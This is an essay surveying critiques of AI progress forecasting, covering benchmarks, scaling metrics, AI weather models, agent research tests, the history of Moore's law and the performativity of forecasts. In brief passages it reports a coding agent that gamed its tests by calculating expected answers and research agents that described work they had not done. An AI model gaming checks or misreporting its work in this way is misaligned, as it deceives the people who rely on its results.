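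Competitions of this kind spread through the field. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Its design closely resembled one from 1989, but graphics chips allowed its makers to use 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. From 2013, researchers published many more papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, a field with one method and one main standard of success. If a record score gets a paper published, the safest choice for researchers is to improve slightly on the method that holds the record.

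The paper counts show that deep learning took over, but they can't show that benchmarks caused it. In Koch and Peterson's own account, several approaches thrived under benchmarking for 25 years. The field narrowed only when graphics chips, huge datasets and money from companies such as Google and Facebook arrived, and Koch and Peterson count these as causes too. DARPA chose the speech task and the measure of success but had no control over which approach would win, and the one that experts had looked down on beat the one they favoured.

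Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up control of their own agenda, and largely because they did, so they do not see the narrowing as simply a mistake. This is good evidence for the weak STS claim, that institutions affect the pace and direction of progress. It also means that forecasters are extending trends from one approach, judged mainly by accuracy. Those trends would be a poor guide if researchers started to care more about, say, how little data a model needs.

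### The meaning of "AGI"

Benchmarks let researchers make progress without agreeing on what intelligence is, but the disagreement matters whenever someone predicts a date for AGI. Some people define AGI by economically valuable work and others by the full range of human mental abilities, so two forecasters can agree about every trend and still give different dates.

Definitions that only set different thresholds on the same scale still give similar dates. If effective compute grows 21.6-fold a year, a 100-fold difference in the compute they require puts them only 1.5 years apart (ln 100 / ln 21.6). The difficulty is greater when a definition includes abilities that nobody has a scale for. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, called it "the fallacy of the first step" to believe that success on toy problems would lead to general intelligence. Koch and Peterson are more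 hopeful about today's systems. They think pursuing accuracy on commercial tasks has brought the field closer to general AI than its theories of mind did.

### Better for whom?

Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, ask what happens to a single standard when a model affects people who don't share it. They distinguish the quality that people care about, which nobody can observe directly, from the metric that stands in for it. When the metric improves with more data, as a scaling law predicts, developers tend to claim that quality has improved as well. Diaz and Madaio object in four steps:

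1. A metric reflects the people whose data are in the test set, which depends on how someone collected the data.
2. A larger dataset includes more distinct groups of people.
3. Those groups can want incompatible things from a model, so they may need different metrics.
4. The risk that one metric will hide such a conflict therefore grows with the dataset.

The third step separates this argument from the familiar complaint about bias. Someone who tests a speech recogniser for bias usually compares its error rate across groups and assumes that the error rate is the right measure. Diaz and Madaio think the measure itself may have to change. Common tests of fairness, for example, grew out of American antidiscrimination law, while researchers in India found that fairness there also depends on caste and religion.

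The fourth step is partly arithmetic. Suppose any two groups have a 1% chance of wanting incompatible things, independently of the other pairs. Five groups make 10 pairs, so the chance of at least one conflict is about 10%. Twenty groups make 190 pairs, and the chance is 85%.

Diaz and Madaio ran no experiment to test whether the conflicts would be serious. They cite studies in which larger models gave less truthful answers to a set of questions, and in which image models trained on more data were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. These are real failures, but each study used one measure throughout. To support their argument, they would need cases where larger scale improves results on one group's measure and worsens them on another's. Diaz and Madaio suggest a better test, which is to redraw the scaling curves with data from different communities and measures that those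 communities chose.

Diaz and Madaio's argument is also much stronger for some abilities than for others. People rarely disagree about whether a program crashes, but they do disagree about what counts as hate speech, and a model with users in a hundred countries will encounter more of that disagreement. The argument doesn't undermine Kaplan and colleagues' formula either, because the formula predicts only how well a model will guess the next token in a given kind of text. Diaz and Madaio are really objecting to the inference that a model that guesses better is "better for everyone".

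### Weather forecasting

Weather is a harder case for the STS argument, because whether it rains does not depend on what anyone thinks of the metric. For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 American meteorologists and forecasters, eight of whom also worked on AI methods. Conventional forecasts come from physics-based simulations of the atmosphere, which national agencies run on supercomputers. In 2022 and 2023 Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind introduced AI models that learn from past weather instead. Huawei reported that its model ran more than 10,000 times faster than a leading physics model.

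Martin and Lin argue that meteorologists and technology companies mean different things by scale. Meteorologists scale up by fitting local measurements into a physically consistent picture of the whole planet, and governments organise this work. Technology companies scale up by adding users, data and computing power, and expect each to bring more of the others. Customers also affect what gets measured. Road agencies put weather stations at trouble spots, although an even grid would have been more useful for a forecasting model.

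The first AI weather models were all trained on ERA-5, a European record of past weather. Scientists make it by using a physics model to fill the gaps between observations, so one interviewee called training on it "a model training a model". Some companies now want to train directly on satellite data, which would free them from public agencies' decisions about what counts as good data.

At one workshop, forecasters told a researcher from DeepMind that they couldn't use an AI model's output because it wasn't physically consistent. One interviewee mentioned outputs like 80 degrees Fahrenheit with two feet of snow. The DeepMind researcher offered to optimise for whatever metrics the forecasters cared about. That would not have solved the whole problem, because people who model rivers, oceans and air pollution feed weather forecasts into their own models, which assume that the inputs obey physics.

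Martin and Lin did not compare forecasts, so their interviews can't show how often the AI models are wrong. But they do explain how a model can set speed records and still be useless to some experts. The researcher's offer was still reasonable, at least for any kind of consistency that someone can write down as a test. Every group would consider a forecast of two feet of snow at 80 degrees a mistake. The institutions mostly influenced which mistakes the developers looked for first.

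### Tasks that are easy to check

Nearly all AI benchmarks use tasks with a clear goal and an easily verified answer, because these are cheap to mark and different markers reach the same result. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so companies train their models most on the work that is easiest to score. Much other work is open-ended, so the goal may change along the way and experts may disagree about whether the result is any good.

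Even a clear test can fail to measure what people wanted. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent, an AI system that works through a task by itself, which made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed every test but had stopped storing data. The agent had spotted a pattern in the test data and was calculating the expected answers.

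*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Results from November 2026 suggest that the division is less clear. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks set among ordinary emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Agents running on the leading models failed about four in ten. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Code is relatively easy to check, so something besides checkability must be making those tasks hard.

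### The CRUX test

Kapoor and Narayanan also help run CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, realistic tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the project's first experiment, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

In the next experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions become unreliable. Claude worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of credit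 for its own use, separate computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors then graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. The authors found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests, often on artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few detection methods, saw them fail, and wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work.

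The agents' own AI reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent and exceeded the nine-page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, in case their own setup had caused the failures. The agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. An outside expert still thought that tighter controls on the agent would fix some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*.

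Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that could answer a quarter of such questions well would still fail on both about 56% of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that their core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Before the experiment, they asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions. The median chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections surprised few of them. The agents' engineering did surprise them, because nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

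A larger test with newer models supports the same conclusion. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for 15 unpublished research directions and the conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Still, GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6. These results should be read with some caution because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge.

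In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's Owen (2026) also concludes from early evidence that it cannot. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also cite an analysis that claims AI's research taste has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Researchers have begun to plot curves of AI progress on open-ended work as well, with conflicting results so far.

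This matters a great deal for forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the CRUX team's own summary, appeals to Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* at 100, research goes about twice as fast if AI can do half of the work, and about nine times as fast if it can do 90%. Nobody has a good measurement of *p*, the share AI can do. The CRUX team accepts that fast progress might not require open-ended research, in which case their result would matter much less.

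### Which forecasts does this weaken?

Forecasters naturally respond by combining many benchmarks, which solves part of the problem. Suppose each benchmark has an independent error and an error that all benchmarks share. Averaging 38 benchmarks, the number Ho and colleagues used, makes the typical effect of the independent errors about six times smaller (√38 ≈ 6.2) but leaves the shared error unchanged. If most benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark, an index built from them will too.

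Machine-checked proofs are a better reply. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of an argument, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. Mathematicians decided which open problems were important, but for their own reasons and often before the AI systems existed. The proofs that AI produced in 2026 also count against a simple reading of CRUX, because finding a proof can take as much imagination and as many fresh starts as any other research, even though checking it is mechanical. Agents may be able to do creative work when they can tell exactly when they have failed, but struggle when they have only a reviewer's opinion.

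The measurement critique therefore barely affects forecasts of training compute and pretraining loss, or forecasts that AI will solve a particular problem whose answer people can check. It makes time-horizon forecasts less precise but doesn't invalidate them. The gap between 11.3 and 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 2.7 doublings, which moves a forecast date by 11 months if horizons double every four months. If the scoring rule raised every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. It would change if newer models cheated more than older ones, so a forecaster should fix the rule in advance and apply it to every model.

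The critique most weakens forecasts that extrapolate from scores on checkable tasks to whole occupations, automated research or AGI. These forecasts need separate evidence about open-ended work, and the direct tests so far are small and mostly discouraging. The tests are also only a few months old, so they can't yet show how quickly the agents are improving.

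## Was Moore's law a fact of nature or an agreement among firms?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate, usually given as every two years. Denser and cheaper chips account for part of the growth in AI training compute. STS scholars often cite the law as a trend that people kept going because they believed in it. That makes it a good test of the strong claim that no trend exists apart from institutions.

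### A forecast from five points

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of a handful of companies making integrated circuits, which carry several transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. These circuits cost much more than the same parts wired together by hand. According to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (Mack, IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the only real customers were NASA and the US military. Other buyers wanted separate transistors so they could design their own circuits. Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that he had been trying to convince people that integrated circuits had an important role, so his forecast was partly a sales pitch.

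His argument, Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was about cost. A piece of silicon costs about the same to process however many components it holds, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But a single flaw can ruin a chip, and a more complex chip is more likely to have one. In a simple model with randomly scattered flaws, the cost per working component is proportional to

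e^(*n*/*n*₀) / *n*

where *n* is the number of components on the chip and *n*₀ is the average number of components per flaw. The cost is lowest when *n* equals *n*₀. If engineers halve the density of flaws, or fit twice as many components into the same area, the cheapest number doubles.

Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest with about 10 components on a chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes how he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. The first point was a single transistor, and doubling from one component every year for 16 years gives 65,536. Moore forecast 65,000. He saw no physical barrier to making nearly every chip work and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed". He expected companies to make that effort if it was profitable.

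By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components. That was half as many as he had forecast, but at one doubling a year the chip was only a year late.

### The 1975 revision

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 into three parts. The doublings in the table are the base-2 logarithms of his factors.

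| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer design, with less wasted space | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

Moore thought that clever design could increase the number of components on a chip by at most another factor of four, because Intel's new memory chip, a charge-coupled device, already packed them almost as tightly as possible. Larger chips and finer lines had together contributed a factor of 640 in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast that the overall rate would slow to about one doubling every two years by 1980.

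The new memory failed because natural background radiation corrupted it. Growth slowed almost at once, so chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast, although he was right about the new rate.

Progress also looks smoother in the record than it was. Moore's 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968 because, as he later explained, none of those years' products came near the limit of what was possible. The omission was reasonable, since he wanted to show that limit. But his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in popular articles in 1977 without making the selection clear. People later applied the law to memory density and processor speed. The historian Cyrus Mody observes, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* (2015), that people have kept reformulating the law to keep it accurate.

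Flexible definitions can make a trend look neater, but they can't create one this large. The number of transistors that manufacturers could economically put on a chip grew from one in 1959 to more than 10 billion by 2015, which is 33 doublings in 56 years.

### Missiles and supercomputers

Donald MacKenzie, co-editor of the anthology on social shaping, developed his account of such trends by studying nuclear missiles. Around 1960, about half the warheads from American Atlas missiles would have landed within three kilometres of the target. For the MX missile of 1986, the distance was about 100 metres. The typical miss distance halved every five or six years, regularly enough to look like a law.

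MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy* that the improvement in missile accuracy was neither natural nor inevitable. Accuracy mattered most to people who wanted to destroy missiles in underground silos. Against such a target, halving the miss distance helps as much as making the bomb eight times more powerful. Some people opposed greater accuracy because the ability to destroy silos might tempt a government to strike first. But many of them assumed that nobody could stop it, even through arms control, so they did little to resist. MacKenzie thinks their resignation helped make the improvement possible.

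Airliners used closely related guidance systems, which track position by sensing acceleration and rotation. Once these systems drifted by only about one nautical mile per hour of flight, accuracy levelled off because airlines had no use for more of it and mostly wanted cheaper, more reliable systems. The physics was the same for airlines and air forces, so physics alone can't explain why missile guidance kept getting more accurate.

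MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, turns this into a general argument about technological trajectories, the economists' term for persistent patterns of technical change. He says a technology never has momentum of its own, although the word "trajectory" suggests it does. People invest because they expect the pattern to continue and think their rivals expect it too, and their investment helps it continue. He calls a trajectory an institution, sustained by routine, belief and the interests of those who depend on it.

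MacKenzie's best evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed that speeds would rise tenfold every five years, or double every 18 months. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert expected chips to become about four times faster, so the designer used multiple processors to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

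The expected rate of improvement also limited designers' ambitions. They aimed for the speed they thought they needed to stay competitive rather than the highest speed possible, because a faster machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few customers would pay more than $20 million.

This is unusually direct evidence that a forecast affected a design. But the designer chose only the tenfold target and the number of processors. He took the fourfold improvement in chips as given, and it depended on what chip makers could manufacture. MacKenzie allowed for this, saying that many technological predictions fail and that the material world helps determine which patterns can become institutions. He also complained that economists and sociologists had studied the effects of Moore's law at length but had published almost nothing about its causes.

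### When did the forecast become a target?

Historians disagree about when companies began to use the law as a guide. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, puts it earliest, arguing that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beating competitors. Intel also depended on other companies for materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry.

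Moore remembered it differently. Thirty years after the 1975 speech, he said he didn't think anyone had been planning a business around his forecast. The two accounts may both be partly right, since Intel could have used the forecast as a target while most of the industry ignored it. But a recollection that late is not strong evidence of what Moore intended at the time.

Mack, who spent his career in chip manufacturing, describes a more gradual change. In his account, the law began as an observation about a young industry. Nobody had to design it as a tool, because it became self-fulfilling as companies saw its benefits and feared falling behind.

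The memory-chip market shows how such pressure could work without an agreement. By the late 1970s, manufacturers had settled on a few standard products and processes. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid 40% of the cost. American companies then tried to use advanced techniques in their 64K memory chips, hoping for a head start on the next generation, but the techniques caused delays. Japanese companies adapted their existing 16K designs, reached the market almost two years earlier, and took most of it.

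Before this competition, a delay at a few American companies could have held back a whole generation of chips. Once it began, a slow company lost its customers, and a company that attempted too much also arrived late. In a sample of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, density doubled about every 26 months. For this to happen, companies only had to expect a rival to release the next chip on time, whether or not they believed in Moore's law.

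Mody gives a different reason for having a shared target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the equipment and materials for each. Changing one step may require changes to several others, and suppliers must begin that work years in advance without knowing everything the others are doing. A published target helps them all prepare for the same date.

Mody compares two extreme views of Moore's law. The historian David Brock likens it to legislation that the industry's leading institutions agreed to maintain. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks it was inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Mody thinks it most resembles an economic law such as supply and demand, which arises from what people do but feels like a fact to each person. Even a chief executive could feel unable to depart from it if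 suppliers and competitors all planned to follow it. Mody's comparison seems more accurate than Brock's for the years when Japanese and American companies were fighting over memory chips, because they had no such agreement. Brock's comparison fits the 1990s better.

### The roadmaps

In 1992 the American industry association began to organise a national technology roadmap, a shared schedule of what chip makers would need and when. It became international in 1998, when Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined. Lécuyer credits Moore and his associates with establishing both versions. The planners looked about 15 years ahead and marked a requirement in red if no known manufacturing method could meet it. Suppliers and university researchers could then see which problems to work on.

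The planners of 1994 expected a new generation every three years, with lines about 0.7 times as wide as the last, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area (1/0.7² ≈ 2). They scheduled lines of 0.18 micrometres for 2001 and 0.13 micrometres for 2004. Manufacturers reached these widths in about 1999 and 2001, so the roadmap did not hold companies to its dates as a law would have. Many seem to have treated it as the schedule their competitors would follow, and tried to beat it. That would still be an effect of a shared expectation, but the industry moved faster than the published rate.

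Coordination became less useful as fewer companies made chips with the most advanced transistors. There were 19 in 2001 and four by 2016. The last edition of the international roadmap appeared that year, with a forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021. Intel's chief executive had said in 2015 that the company's pace was closer to two and a half years than two.

A broader roadmap replaced the old one, and the remaining manufacturers kept making denser chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC introduced new generations in 2020 and late 2022. So the industry could advance without the original roadmap. The industry's slower progress is hard to interpret, because engineering problems grew while coordination weakened.

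A shared belief in Moore's law can't have caused the fastest growth in the number of components on a chip. That number doubled every year from 1959 to 1975, before there was any industry roadmap and before most of the industry had heard of the law. Growth was slower in the decades when the law was famous.

### Other technologies

Economists and physicists have looked for similar trends in products that never had a famous law. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik compared his formula with a general version of Moore's law and four other formulas. They used the costs and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. The two main formulas were

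Moore: cost = *B* × e^(−*rt*)

Wright: cost = *A* × *x*^(−*w*)

where *t* is time, *x* is cumulative production, and the other letters are constants for each technology. Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the early years of a record and checked its predictions against the later years. Wright's formula predicted costs best, and Moore's came close behind. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, typically grew by 0.025 for each additional year of the forecast.

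The two formulas did about equally well because production also tended to grow exponentially. Suppose cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which happens every two years. Cost then falls 20% every two years, so a forecast based only on time does as well as one based on cumulative production.

If people stopped investing in a product and making it, Wright's formula predicts that its cost would stop falling, while Moore's predicts that it would keep falling. Most of the data comes from growing industries, so it can't easily distinguish between the two. A very regular trend can therefore still depend on continued investment, as MacKenzie argues.

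In 2016 Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by the same average amount each year plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks, *τ* is the number of years ahead being forecast, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster than the first as the forecast extends further.

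Suppose the logarithm of a cost falls by 0.10 a year with a *K* of 0.15, roughly as it has for solar panels. After ten years the expected cost is 37% of today's. A typical error in that forecast is a factor of 1.7 in either direction if it is based on 30 past yearly changes, and 2.3 if it is based on only five.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They repeatedly used five past yearly changes in cost to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Because shocks in one year tended to carry over into the next, Farmer and Lafond added a correction, which raises the factor of 1.7 in the example to about 2.1. After this correction and an adjustment for how erratic each technology's costs were, the forecast errors for very different products followed nearly the same distribution.

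Hardly any of these industries had anything like the semiconductor roadmap, so their records are good evidence that regular progress doesn't require a formal agreement. They are weaker evidence against MacKenzie, because chemical companies also watch their competitors and invest according to what they expect. The trends may also look more dependable than they are, because technologies that stalled early are probably underrepresented. A product appears in the data only if people kept making it and recording its price.

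### Why that pace was possible

Coordination and competition can explain why chip makers kept up a certain pace, but physics and manufacturing made that pace possible. Mack reports that the share of chips that worked rose from about 20% in the 1970s to 80 or 90%. Machines for printing circuits became 100 times more expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times faster. Together with larger silicon wafers, these gains kept the cost of a given area of silicon nearly constant for decades while manufacturers fitted more transistors into it.

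In the decade before 2015, the cost of a given area of chip rose about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank about 25% a year. The cost of a transistor therefore fell about 17.5% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If the cost per area had risen more than 33% a year, each transistor would have become more expensive even while shrinking at the same rate. Companies could still have agreed to keep shrinking transistors, but they would have lost their main economic reason to do so.

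A shared plan couldn't make difficult equipment arrive on time either. The industry had expected to use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can print finer lines, as early as 2004, but large-scale production with it began around 2019. In the meantime, manufacturers used slower methods that printed the finest features in several steps.

Processor speed is the clearest comparison. The engineer Robert Dennard had shown that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage both shrink to 0.7 of their former values, it switches about 1.4 times faster and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip produces no more heat than before. In the early 2000s, transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without increasing the leakage. At a constant voltage, the same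 increase in speed and density roughly doubles the heat from each square centimetre.

The industry's planners had expected processors to run at more than ten gigahertz by 2010, but most stayed between about two and four. Speed and density were on the same roadmap, chip makers faced the same competitors on both, and customers wanted both. Yet density kept rising while speed stalled. A forecaster who knew only how committed the chip makers were could not have told which trend would last, and the same limit applies to forecasting AI from how committed companies are now.

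## Can a forecast of AI progress change that progress?

Chip makers planned around Moore's law partly because they expected their rivals to do the same. AI companies also base spending on forecasts, so a forecast of AI progress might speed that progress up, or slow it down if it frightens people enough. STS scholars call both effects performativity. Some of the best evidence comes from finance, where researchers can compare a model's predictions with large records of prices.

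### Four kinds of performativity

In his 2006 book on financial models, *An Engine, Not a Camera*, Donald MacKenzie distinguished four kinds of performativity. Generic performativity means only that people use a theory in their work. Effective performativity means that using the theory changes what happens. In Barnesian performativity, which MacKenzie named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the theory makes the world more like what the theory describes. In counterperformativity, using the theory makes it less true.

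MacKenzie's main case is the 1973 Black-Scholes model of option prices. An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. The model calculates what the option should cost from the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price tends to fluctuate. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, many prices were far from the model's. Traders began to carry sheets of calculated prices onto the trading floor. They bought options priced below the sheets and sold options priced above them, which moved prices towards the model's. By the late 1970s the typical gap between market and model prices was about 2%. MacKenzie did not attribute the whole change to the sheets, because trading costs, which the model ignores, also fell in those years.

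The same theory led to a case of counterperformativity. In the 1980s fund managers used it to design portfolio insurance, a way of limiting losses by selling as the market falls. They calculated how much to sell by assuming that their sales would not move prices. In October 1987 so many of them sold at once that they probably did move prices. American shares fell more than 20% on 19 October, which should practically never happen if the model is right. Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed. Since then, traders have charged more for protection against crashes than the original model implies, and the model has not fit prices as closely as it did before.

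AI forecasts are harder to study in this way because nobody can rerun the same years without the forecast. If a forecast comes true, it may have helped cause the result or may simply have been right. But researchers can still ask which of the predicted outcomes people could have changed by believing the forecast.

### Belief in scaling

MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, describes a history of AI in which belief came before most of the evidence. For decades, most AI researchers considered neural networks less promising than programs built from explicit rules. A minority kept working on them even though other methods usually performed slightly better. Geoffrey Hinton, one of them, later concluded that the main problem had been that the networks were too small. AlexNet won its contest in 2012 using two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, and for the next couple of years a typical research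 project still used no more than eight chips. Technology companies then took over, and the compute used for leading models has since grown four- to fivefold a year.

Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 with what Altman has described as a nearly religious belief that neural networks would keep improving with scale. They acted on it by building larger and larger language models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used data from those models to work out their scaling laws. The belief therefore helped produce the evidence for it, though the results could have contradicted it.

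Investors followed. MacKenzie cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. Citigroup expects total AI investment of $7.8 trillion from 2025 to 2030, more than the United States is likely to spend on defence in those years. In Pennsylvania, a new gas-fired power plant for data centres will generate more electricity than Scotland uses at its winter peak. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted a picture of a planned Meta data centre laid over a map of Manhattan, which MacKenzie at first assumed a critic had made.

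MacKenzie's main worry is about diminishing returns. Altman wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal gain requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds about nine points to a model's ECI score. If methods and prices stayed the same, going from a $100 million training run to a $1 billion run would add about nine points, and the next nine would take a $10 billion run. As companies move further along this curve, the trend depends more on investors' confidence.

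MacKenzie suggests that companies continue anyway because they may think the best model will take most of the market, even if it is only slightly better, or hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI. He worries that the fear of missing out will keep them investing until some minor event ends the boom, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable model briefly threatened to do in early 2025. Such a crash would be a good example of counterperformativity. Confident forecasts would have encouraged so much spending that the spending collapsed, and compute would then have grown more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

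The hope that small improvements would add up to something dramatic looks much more plausible now than when MacKenzie wrote in February 2026. OpenAI's loss on its test data has fallen only from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with an unreleased model. Returns can diminish in loss without diminishing in what people can do with the model.

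### What belief can and can't change

In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, loss depends on training compute and a fixed exponent of 0.050. Belief can change the compute, because investors who expect progress will pay for more chips. If confident investors fund a fourfold increase in compute each year, loss falls 6.7% a year, compared with 3.4% if warier investors fund only a doubling. After five years, loss has fallen by 29% in the first case and 16% in the second.

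A forecast that gives a date for a certain level of loss can be performative, meaning that it can affect when that level is reached. But the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.050 whether or not people believe the forecast, because expecting a given amount of compute to lower the loss further doesn't make it do so.

Belief in AI progress can still contribute to it indirectly by attracting researchers to the field, but this depends on whether they find methods that use compute better. Careless scaling can even make models worse. Lonneke van der Plas, who works on language models for Maltese, told MacKenzie that much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation. A model trained on all the Maltese text online does much worse than one trained on a careful selection.

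OpenAI's record is a useful test because few companies have believed in scale more firmly. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a loss of about 0.91. The base model behind o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, was still at about 0.90. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss fell sharply only in early 2026, although OpenAI had both the belief and the money throughout.

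In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then catch up quickly by training larger models on chips it already had. gw presents this as the default explanation rather than as established fact. If it is right, the chips were bought because of belief in AI progress, but when they became useful depended on solving engineering problems.

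Outsiders can't yet check how much of the faster decline in loss came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the two causes.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because the test data come from OpenAI's own code and recent models train more heavily on code. Models whose weights anyone can download provide some evidence against this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured such models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and the three sets of results agreed closely, though OpenAI's models might still differ.

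### AGI as destiny

If belief matters mainly because it brings in money, then how company leaders encourage it matters too. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is about 10,000. Altman makes confident declarations, while Amodei adds many qualifications and discusses biology and other fields in detail.

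Barkett treats the essays as sociotechnical imaginaries. Unlike the governments that Jasanoff and Kim studied, companies have no elections or armies behind them, but Barkett thinks the concept still applies, because their visions also settle who has the authority to shape a technology. Both essays make the same four rhetorical moves:

- Each writer declines the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei, for example, criticises people who talk about AGI like prophets, and goes on to imagine the defeat of most diseases.
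- Each presents AGI as the next stage of human history, so that its arrival seems natural.
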